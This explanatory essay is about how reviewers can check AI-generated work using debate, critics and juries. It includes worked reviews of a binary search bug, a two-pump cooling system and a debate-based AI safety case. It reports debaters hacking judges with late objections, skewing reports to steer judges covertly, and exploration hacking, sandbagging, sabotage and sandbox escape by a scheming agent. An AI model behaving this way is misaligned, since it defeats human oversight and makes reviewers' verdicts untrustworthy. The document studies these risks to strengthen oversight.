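Telling Bob to be honest didn't prevent this. One set of instructions called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions. Early in training he often did, but by the end he rarely conceded anything and behaved the same as a Bob told to attack. A reviewer shouldn't rely on an instruction to be fair if the critic's training rewards something else.

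Wells, Velja and colleagues saw similar behaviour with different models in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (2026). Copies of Qwen3-30B debated solutions to mathematics problems, and a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged the solutions. In the longer version of the debate, the critic spoke last. It learned to say at first that the solution appeared correct, then call it wrong in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. A stronger judge had the same problem, but it developed more slowly.

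Even so, the proposer's accuracy kept rising. A judge can be wrong very often and still reward right answers more than wrong ones. If it approves 40% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, for example, the proposer wins approval eight times as often when it is right, so it learns to give right answers. Wells and colleagues warn that their plots come from a single run of each method, and that they worked harder on the prompts for debate than for consultancy.

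Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic, Bob, may lie during training, and they compare him to a highly motivated defence attorney. After training, they keep only Alice's first answer. This approach doesn't protect a reviewer who is judging a single piece of work. In the example above, she would throw away 60% of the sound answers.

### Does a word limit remove useful criticism?

In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. Alice's accuracy then collapsed. DeepMind therefore had to limit Bob's visible critique to 50, 100 or 150 words, though he could reason privately at any length. With the 150-word limit, he was more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but Alice's accuracy remained stable.

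Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that the word limit may also keep out substantive criticism, so that the judge misses subtle flaws. Runs with different limits reached similar peak accuracy, which gives some reassurance. If many useful objections had needed more than 50 words, the critic with a 150-word limit should have helped more. But nobody could measure how much a long, honest critique would have helped, because the critic used the extra space to hack the judge.

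Competition mathematics also suits short critiques, because one wrong step can ruin an answer and a critic can often name it in a sentence. A fault that appears only when three parts of a program run in a certain order takes longer to explain. Critics can also be hard to train. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, the critic learned slowly, although the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too erratic or that critiques too rarely changed them.

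A reviewer can lessen this drawback by limiting the length of the argument but not of the evidence. She might allow 100 words for the objection and let the critic attach a test, a calculation or a source of any length. The critic should mark which attachment to check first, because otherwise it could overwhelm her with attachments.

### Right verdicts that carry another message

All these safeguards are meant to produce a correct verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even when the verdict is correct and the reports are accurate, the debater can still choose which true things to say, how to frame them and what order to put them in.

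Suppose the lift's brake meets the standard, and a debater could prove it with any of several sets of test results. The debater always chooses results that make one supplier's pads look good. Across fifty such reviews, the engineer never approves a bad brake, but she comes to prefer that supplier, even though nobody asked her to compare suppliers.

Holland and colleagues describe such a debater as having two objectives. The task objective, Φ, is to win the debate. The latent objective, Ψ, is some other effect on the judge. The debater picks the strategy that maximises the expected value of

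Φ + λΨ, while keeping the expected value of Φ at or above γ,

where λ is how much it cares about the other effect and γ is the level of success it must keep up. If only one strategy could win, the debater would have no freedom. Usually there are many.

In the 2023 debate protocol, one debater reports a probability for each step of a computation. If the opponent disputes a report, the judge rejects it only if her own estimate differs from it by at least 1/(4d), where d is 150 times K, rounded up, and K measures how much the conclusion depends on each step. When K is 1, this margin is 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. A debater can skew its reports by less than the margin and still expect to win.

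Each shaded report reveals very little about the hidden message, but the total amount revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. It also grows with the square of the shading, so a debater who halves the shading needs about four times as many rounds to convey the same amount. Holland and colleagues measure how much a transcript reveals about the message, whether or not the judge notices it, so their result doesn't show that a real judge would change her opinion.

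The proposed remedy is for the opponent to look for small errors that lean the same way across successive rounds. This gives the judge more work and limits the debater's freedom without removing it. In ordinary reviews, somebody could compare many finished transcripts and check whether they repeatedly favour a supplier or policy that the questions weren't about.

### Mistakes that every judge makes

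A judge's systematic errors are more dangerous than her random slips, which are hard to exploit because a debater can't predict them. Suppose a judge always misjudges a certain 2% of small claims, and a dishonest debater has 100 independent arguments for a false conclusion, each resting on a different small claim. The chance that at least one rests on a claim she misjudges is about 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). A debater who knows the judge's weaknesses can exploit this by choosing that argument, unless the opponent can move the dispute away from that claim.

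In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving explains that the theory of debate starts from a full review that would take too much work to carry out, and assumes that this review, with all its human judgments, would give a safe answer. Debate only skips steps in the review, so if people's errors would have made the full review wrong, even a perfectly played debate can reproduce the mistake.

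Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) call for solutions to this problem in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. Carro and colleagues report that the paper shows how systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues on theoretical grounds that a varied jury could reduce the risk. Voudouris and colleagues also consider it crucial to know how judges perform on the worst claims a debater could steer them to, because good average accuracy could hide poor performance on those claims.

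The case for juries depends on judges making different mistakes. If each judge is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of seven 97%. If they all make the same errors, seven judges are still right only 80% of the time. *SLMJury (2026)* gives a formula for the cases in between, from which it follows that K judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth about

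K / [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.8, seven judges are worth about 1.2. The study's best jury of three AI models scored just 0.06 percentage points higher than its best single judge, while costing about three times as much to run.

Models from different companies can share errors too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges (2026)* looked at cases where a decision model called Jev was confidently wrong. In 82 of 83 such cases, the median verdict of three stronger language models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, was the same wrong answer. The answer key may be wrong in some of these cases, but a company can't assume that models from three different developers judge independently.

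Carro and colleagues had juries of seven AI judges discuss the question after a debate. When the judges were a mix of models, their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. When they were copies of one model, it fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change small enough to be chance. The mixed judges had also received different personal descriptions, so it isn't clear whether the models or the descriptions made the difference.

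Pressure to agree made things worse. In panels of three copies that had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, and 53.8% of judges in the minority changed their answers, compared with 5.1% of those in the majority. In panels that didn't have to agree, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one. Like the human results, these findings favour having reviewers vote separately rather than meet. A company should also choose reviewers with different training and experience.

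### What the safeguards cost

The most direct protection is for the judge to count only the checks she has carried out. If the engineer opens the certificate, the false claim about its date does no harm. Checking takes time, and true objections that she can't check won't count towards her verdict, so she should record them as open.

*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a debate design with a similar rule. The judge should not be confident in a debater's answer without a fully satisfactory reason to believe it, even if that debater was clearer and answered every point. This leaves more questions undecided. In the human experiments by Carro and colleagues, judges who had read a debate were right 61.3% of the time. Verdicts with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75.0% of the time, but made up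 only 27.6% of the total.

Fixing the claims before the debate makes it harder for debaters to change the subject. Both sides agree in writing on what the question means and what would refute each answer. To prevent late attacks, Wells and colleagues suggest having both debaters submit their final statements at the same time and penalising the critic if the proposer can show that an objection is spurious. A drawback of fixed claims is that an honest critic may find a new problem late. The judge can let the critic add it if the other side then gets time to reply.

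The rules can also require debaters to support factual claims with something the judge can inspect. The FAR.AI talk mentions links to scientific papers and code that she can run. This works well against invented facts but poorly against selective evidence, since a debater may cite a real paper that is the only one of ten to support the claim. For the brake, the engineer should ask for the complete test log and let the opponent choose from it as well. A strict rule would also exclude expert knowledge that has no source to link to.

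None of these measures shows whether judge hacking has begun. To detect it, somebody has to keep testing the judge during the real work on answers already known to be right or wrong, as in the pilot. When AI models do the judging, Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect humans mainly to run such audits and to design and improve the rules. The audits have to include both right and wrong answers, because DeepMind's judge-only training led the judge to accept wrong solutions, while the critic trained by Wells and colleagues led the judge to reject right ones.

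Detecting a change in how often a judge approves wrong answers can take many more answers than a small pilot. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% takes about 200 wrong answers before the change and 200 after it, by the same formula as for comparing debate with no help. Whoever runs the audit must also keep these answers out of the AI system's training, or the system may learn to behave well only when it recognises one of them.

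## Worked reviews of a program, a cooling system and an AI safety case

A submission usually contains some claims that a reviewer can check directly, some that the reviewer can check only with a hint, and some that nobody can check yet. It helps to list and sort these claims before reading the work closely.

### A search program that worked for nine years

Binary search finds a target item in a sorted list, much as people look up a word in a paper dictionary. The program keeps two positions, `low` and `high`, which mark the part of the list where the target could still be. It compares the target with the middle item of that part, discards the half that can't contain the target, and repeats until it finds the target or no items remain.

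Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, described a bug in the version he had written for Java's standard library. It had been there for about nine years when it broke somebody's program. The bug is in the line that finds the middle:

`int mid = (low + high) / 2;`

Suppose an AI system submits this program today and claims that it works on every sorted array (Java's name for this kind of list). The reviewer can sort the claims like this:

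| Claim | How she can check it |
|---|---|
| The program finds 31 in the list 4, 9, 17, 22, 31, 40, 58 | Directly, by running it |
| The part left to search shrinks on every pass | Directly, by reading the code, if `mid` always lies between `low` and `high` |
| `mid` always lies between `low` and `high` | With a hint |
| The program works on every sorted array and every target | Not by running it, because there are too many cases |

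The claim about `mid` looks like one she could check by reading, because the average of two numbers always lies between them. This is probably why so many people missed the bug. The computer scientist Jon Bentley had proved a version of the program correct in his book *Programming Pearls* and then tested it. He described the same line as setting the middle to the average of the two positions, rounded down. That description is correct for ordinary integers, but Java stores these positions as 32-bit integers, which can't exceed 2,147,483,647. A larger sum wraps round and becomes negative.

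Now a critic gives the reviewer a hint: "low = 1,500,000,000, high = 1,600,000,000". The true sum is 3,100,000,000. Wrapping subtracts 2³², which gives −1,194,967,296, and half of that is −597,483,648. No array has an item at a negative position, so Java stops with an error. In the C language, the results are unpredictable.

This proves that the line is wrong for those two values, but the reviewer also has to check whether the program can reach them. It can't, because `low` never rises above one more than a midpoint, and a correctly calculated midpoint is at most half of 2,147,483,647, so `low` can't exceed 1,073,741,824 before the program fails. It could if the search began partway through the array, as some versions allow. An AI system defending its program could truthfully point out that the values are unreachable, and a reviewer in a hurry might drop the objection.

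She shouldn't, because she knows from the hint which sum to check. She takes an array of 1,600,000,001 items and searches for an item near the end. On the first pass, `low` is 0 and `high` is 1,600,000,000, so `mid` is 800,000,000. The target is in the upper half, so `low` becomes 800,000,001. On the second pass, `low + high` is 2,400,000,001, which is too large. The program can reach this case and the claim covers it, so the claim is false.

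### Why the tests passed

The sum of the two positions is never more than twice the last position in the array, so it can overflow only if the array has more than 2³⁰ (about a billion) items. Someone who tested every array length from 1 to 1,000, searching for every item in each, would run 500,500 successful searches and never see a sum above 1,998. Bloch writes that arrays of a billion items were inconceivable when Bentley wrote his book but common at Google by 2006.

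Even a test on a huge array could miss the bug. With 2³⁰ + 1 items, the program fails only when the target is larger than the second-last item. If a tester searched for one item chosen at random, the chance of hitting the bug would be about one in a billion. (Bloch gives the threshold as 2³⁰ items, but at that length the largest possible sum is 2³¹ − 2, which still fits.)

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, likewise warns reviewers of AI-written code that a change can pass its tests even if the tests never exercised the behaviour that mattered. Jarmak also reports that one AI model submitted work in all of its trials, but an independent check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of them.

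### What the repair leaves open

One of Bloch's repairs is `low + (high - low) / 2`. For the failing case, this gives 800,000,001 + 399,999,999 = 1,200,000,000, which is correct. The reviewer can also check the new line for every case at once. Inside the loop, `low` is never negative and never exceeds `high`, so the difference fits in 32 bits, and adding half of it to `low` can't give a result above `high`.

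That settles only one line of the program. Suppose another version has the same overflow, and its loop also continues only while `low < high`, when it should continue while `low <= high`. If asked to find 7 in a list that contains only 7, this version never enters the loop and reports that 7 isn't there. The critic would give the same hint about the overflow, and the same repair would fix it, but the program would still be wrong.

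Bloch's own repair for C also had a flaw. His post first suggested adding the two positions as ordinary signed numbers and then treating the sum as a number that can't be negative. But the sum may already have overflowed by then, and the C standard doesn't define what happens after that. Four days later, *Binary Searches and Mergesorts Still Broken?* (2006) argued that Bloch had missed the root of the problem and that the C version had another problem as well. Bloch corrected the line in February 2008, after Antoine Trux of Nokia pointed out that the standard didn't guarantee it would work.

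According to *a survey of binary search*, programmers also argued about whether the bug is in binary search itself or in the way computers store whole numbers. A reviewer can avoid this argument by writing down whether she is approving the method, which is correct on paper, or Bloch's original Java program, which has the bug.

To approve the whole program, the reviewer needs an argument that covers every case. A quiz about binary search in Communications of the ACM asked readers to find such an argument for its sixth version. She could ask the AI system for a machine-checked proof, but it must be about 32-bit numbers, because a proof about whole numbers with no size limit would repeat Bentley's mistake. Until she has an argument that covers every case, her record should state that the overflow is confirmed, that the new line can't overflow, and that she has only tested the rest.

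### Two pumps on one breaker

An AI system designs a cooling system with two pumps, either of which can do the job alone. The AI reports that each pump has a 0.01 chance of failing when needed, that the failures are independent, and that the chance of both failing is therefore 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

The engineer reviewing the design can check several of these claims directly. She can run each pump alone and measure the temperature. She can compare the 0.01 with the pumps' records, if the records cover enough starts, and she can do the multiplication. But she can't confirm that the pumps fail independently just by inspecting them, because that depends on everything they share.

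Engineers set out such reasoning in a *fault tree*. They write the event they want to avoid at the top, here "no cooling", and the failures that could cause it underneath. An AND gate joins failures that must all happen to cause the event, and an OR gate joins failures that are each enough to cause it. The AI system's tree has a single AND gate, which means there is no cooling if pumps A and B both fail.

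A critic then gives the engineer a hint: "Both run from one breaker, see the wiring drawing." (A breaker is a switch that cuts the power when something goes wrong.) She traces each pump's supply line on the drawing and finds that both lead to the same breaker. The electrician may not have followed the drawing, so she also opens the breaker while both pumps are running, if it is safe to do so, and sees both stop.

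The tree now needs an OR gate at the top, because cooling fails if the breaker fails or if both pumps fail. If the breaker has a 0.001 chance of failing, the total is

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0011.

That is 11 times the reported figure, and the breaker accounts for about 91% of it. If the 0.01 came from tests of the pumps as installed, it may already include some breaker failures, but the total still rounds to 0.0011.

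This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one event disables several parts that should back each other up, as with the hospital generators that shared a fuel tank. In a software incident Jarmak describes, one fault could reach both a database and the data needed to recover it. A recovery procedure can also pass its test while relying on credentials that someone could misuse to destroy the means of recovery.

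The tree also helps the engineer choose a remedy. She lists the smallest sets of failures that are enough to stop the cooling, which engineers call minimal cut sets. Here they are "breaker" and "pump A and pump B". A set with only one member is usually the one to fix first:

| Design | Chance of losing cooling |
|---|---|
| As submitted | 0.00110 |
| Pumps that fail half as often | 0.00102 |
| A separate breaker for each pump | 0.00012 |

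The last figure assumes that the two breakers fail independently. If both take their power from the same switchboard, that switchboard is a single point of failure.

### Why the missing branches are the hard part

The hint saved the engineer a great deal of work, because testing the system would have taken far longer than checking the drawing. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of losing both pumps is no more than 0.0001, she would need almost 30,000 joint starts without a double failure, which would take 82 years at one a day. A thousand such starts would be weak evidence, because even with the shared breaker she would see a run that long without a double failure about a third of the time.

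But it doesn't show that the tree is complete. The pumps may also share a water tank, a control program, a room that could flood, or a technician who fits the same seal backwards in both. Each new branch can only raise the total, so if the numbers already in the tree are right, 0.0011 is a lower limit on the chance of failure. An engineer who needs an upper limit is relying on a claim of absence, namely that no important cause is missing.

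Engineers often allow for causes they can't name by assuming that some fraction of each pump's failures would also stop the other pump. If that fraction is 10%, the chance of losing both is 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108, so unnamed causes add about as much risk as the breaker. The calculation is easy, but the 10% has to come from experience with similar equipment, and this equipment may be different.

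She can get further by going through a list of everything the pumps might share, such as power, water, controls, location, maintenance and manufacturer. For each item, she asks the critic for a drawing or record that shows whether the pumps share it. She can also change the design so that there is less to check. For example, giving one pump a diesel engine and its own tank removes several branches. She still can't prove that nothing is missing, and she should write that next to the final number.

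### A safety case for an AI researcher

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them for the most advanced AI systems, arguing that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

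In 2025 Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) sketched a safety case that relies on debate. In their scenario, an AI company uses an AI agent for its own research, in a data centre with no outside connection. The agent receives a research question, works on it for perhaps 12 hours, and sends back a paper that would have taken people one to two weeks. The company then resets the data centre.

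The company trains the agent through prover-estimator debate, in which Bob estimates the probability of each part of Alice's claim. It also continues the training while the agent is in use. The argument for safety has four main claims:

- Training has taught the debaters to play the game about as well as possible.
- Debaters who play that well give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases, ε.
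- The error rate stays below ε while the company uses the agent.
- An agent that makes so few errors can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Nobody has built this system, so a reviewer can only ask what evidence each claim would need and whether she could check it. Splitting the four claims further gives her a mixed list:

| Claim | Evidence | Type |
|---|---|---|
| The debaters' rewards have stopped rising | Training records | Direct |
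| Training continues during use, as often as planned | Settings and logs | Direct |
| Well-played debates reach nearly the same answers as a full review of every argument | A proof | Hinted |
| Human judges have few systematic errors | Trial debates with known answers | Hinted, in part |
| Sabotage would take many bad actions | A study of possible attacks | Hinted |
| Small errors in the judgments don't change the result of the full review | None yet | Not yet checkable |
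| Training has found the best strategy, which is honesty | Weak | Not yet checkable |

A critic could help the reviewer check all the claims that need hints. It could point out a faulty step in the proof, as Chen, Li and Xun did with an earlier version of the prover-estimator theorem. It could show the reviewer a question that human judges regularly get wrong, or a way to sabotage the research with fewer bad actions than the study assumed. The agent might also use a term in two senses, as the dishonest debater did with "the iceberg". UK AISI acknowledges that prover-estimator debate doesn't prevent this, but a critic could make it easy to see by quoting both passages.

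None of these hints would prove the claims true. Judges who do well on mathematics, where somebody can look up the answers, may still do worse on open research questions. UK AISI doesn't know how low the rate of systematic error would have to be.

### Has training found honest behaviour?

The claim about training is the most difficult. When the rewards stop rising, neither debater is still improving through small changes to its strategy. The safety case needs the stronger claim that neither debater could do noticeably better with any other strategy. In game theory, the first condition is a local equilibrium and the second is a global one, and training may reach the first without reaching the second.

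UK AISI is most concerned about *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training won't reinforce it. For example, Bob might know an objection that would expose many of Alice's wrong answers but never use it. His rewards would then level off just as they would if no such objection existed, so the reviewer could read the training records correctly and still not discover it.

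A hint could show that training has not finished. UK AISI suggests keeping Alice as she is and training Bob further against her. If Bob finds a way to win much more often, better play was possible, and the reviewer can confirm this by running the debates. If he doesn't, his failure is evidence that training has finished only to the extent that he was really searching, and if he was holding back before, he may still be. UK AISI therefore strongly expects to need new methods that look inside the model, and it calls the lack of a robust guarantee a major gap.

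The institute left blank the evidence for two of its claims: that small errors in the judgments don't matter, and that exploration hacking is the main thing that could go wrong in training. It concludes that nobody can yet make a strong safety argument from this sketch. The institute could easily have filled the gaps with plausible reasoning, but a reviewer should welcome blanks like these because they show where the argument needs work.

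### Shared breakers in the safety case

Like the cooling system, the safety case depends on independence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each 12-hour run involves 1,000 actions, that 0.1% of the agent's actions are bad, and that sabotage takes ten bad actions in one run. If bad actions occur independently, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in nine million. But over 100 runs, a rate of 0.1% allows 100 bad actions, and an agent that chose when to misbehave could commit all 100 in one run without raising its average rate.

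UK AISI treats every error as if the agent were a highly competent schemer. It relies on frequent retraining to keep the error rate down and on resets to keep the agent from coordinating between runs. The reviewer therefore has to check the error rate within each run, which is harder than checking the average because debate may fail to catch the errors that matter. She also has to check that the resets work. UK AISI warns that the agent might interfere with them, or that separate runs might coordinate without communicating because the same model makes the decisions in each.

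As a further check, a version of the model debates the finished paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. But a paper that exploits a mistake the judge always makes will pass every debate, just as two pumps on one breaker both stop when the breaker trips.

The list of possible harms has to be complete too. UK AISI considers three: sabotaged research, malicious code hidden in the output, and escape from the data centre. It separately claims that these cover all the relevant harms, and proposes to support that claim with expert advice. The format it uses requires such a claim whenever the sub-claims don't logically guarantee the main claim.

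### What OpenAI wants training teams to show

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning (training by reward) run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the later use of a model inside or outside the company.

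UK AISI's sketch tries to show that training makes the system honest. OpenAI's guidelines also ask for measures that would limit the damage if it isn't, and a reviewer could test many of these directly or with a hint:

| What the guidelines ask for | A possible check |
|---|---|
| Records of agents' actions that nobody can alter | Try to alter one |
| A run that pauses by itself if nobody answers a priority alert | Send a test alert and leave it unanswered |
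| Monitoring that catches known kinds of misbehaviour | Plant examples and count how many it catches |
| Sandboxes (closed test environments) that keep a model in | Have people and models try to break out |
| Limits on how often a model recognises a test | Look for signs in its reasoning and behaviour |

Only the first two checks come close to settling their claims. The planted examples cover only kinds of misbehaviour that somebody has thought of. If an escape attempt succeeds, the reviewer can repeat the steps to confirm that the sandbox has a hole, but a failed attempt proves little. A model that recognises tests without showing any sign of it would pass the last check and might also behave well in other safety tests, so this weakness could undermine several pieces of evidence.

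OpenAI also wants another team member to write a dissent report that looks for flaws in the safety case and independently estimates the risk, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the training run. This resembles a short debate with a panel of judges, and its value will depend on whether the dissenter has the time, access and incentive to find a flaw. As a colleague, the dissenter may also share the training team's assumptions.

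Under the guidelines, approval is provisional. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole, the company must be ready to immediately pause all affected training. For the cooling system, this would mean stopping the machine when someone finds the shared breaker and keeping it off until the engineer has revised the tree.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. One of the headings concerns whether the list of remaining risks is complete, and he worries about relying on lists at all. This is the problem of missing branches again, and it is worse if the system under review can find a branch that its reviewers didn't think of.

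In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors whose work will complement its safety cases. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes four claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will assess: training didn't reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, strong tests don't provoke subversion, models haven't attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

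The claim about internal use is the easiest of these to check, because it covers a fixed set of past events. If the records are complete, a critic can search them and give the assessor a transcript to read. Still, a model could have attempted something that looks innocent in the transcript. The claim that reasoning behind subversion would be detectable is harder to check, because it covers attempts that haven't happened yet. Apollo can test detection on examples it creates, and it plans to publish its findings along with the questions it couldn't assess.

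OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November, prioritises containment during research, then alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model internally. That order makes sense while nobody can show that training has produced honest behaviour, because a reviewer can at least try to break a sandbox.

### A record sheet for the next review

| | Program | Cooling system | AI safety case |
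|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The repaired line can't overflow | Either pump can cool the machine alone | Rewards have stopped rising |
| Hinted | The original line overflows on large arrays | Both pumps depend on one breaker | A step in the proof is wrong |
| Not yet checkable | The program has no other bugs | No other shared cause is missing | Training has found honest behaviour |

The program's entry in the bottom row is the most likely to move, because someone could write a machine-checked proof for a program this short. The engineer can shorten her list of possible shared causes but can't finish it. For the safety case, researchers first have to invent the check.

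A reviewer can keep a record of each claim on a sheet like the following one, filled in here for the pumps:

| Field | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One sentence that could turn out to be false, with its limits | The two pumps fail independently |
| Type | Direct, hinted or not yet checkable | Hinted |
| Hint | The exact words and who supplied them | "Both run from one breaker, see the wiring drawing", from the AI critic |
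| Check performed | What the reviewer did herself | Traced both supply lines, then opened the breaker and saw both pumps stop |
| Result | Confirmed, refuted or undecided | Refuted; the estimate rises from 0.0001 to 0.0011 |
| What stays unchecked | Anything the conclusion still depends on | The breaker's failure rate; other shared causes |

She should fill in the claim before she reads any hints, so that nobody can quietly change it during the argument. "Check performed" should contain only what she did herself. Anything she accepted on the critic's word belongs under "What stays unchecked".

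The sheet is also useful after the review. If an electrician later gives each pump its own breaker, whoever is responsible for the system can see from it that the independence result is out of date and that the new breakers and their common supply need checking.
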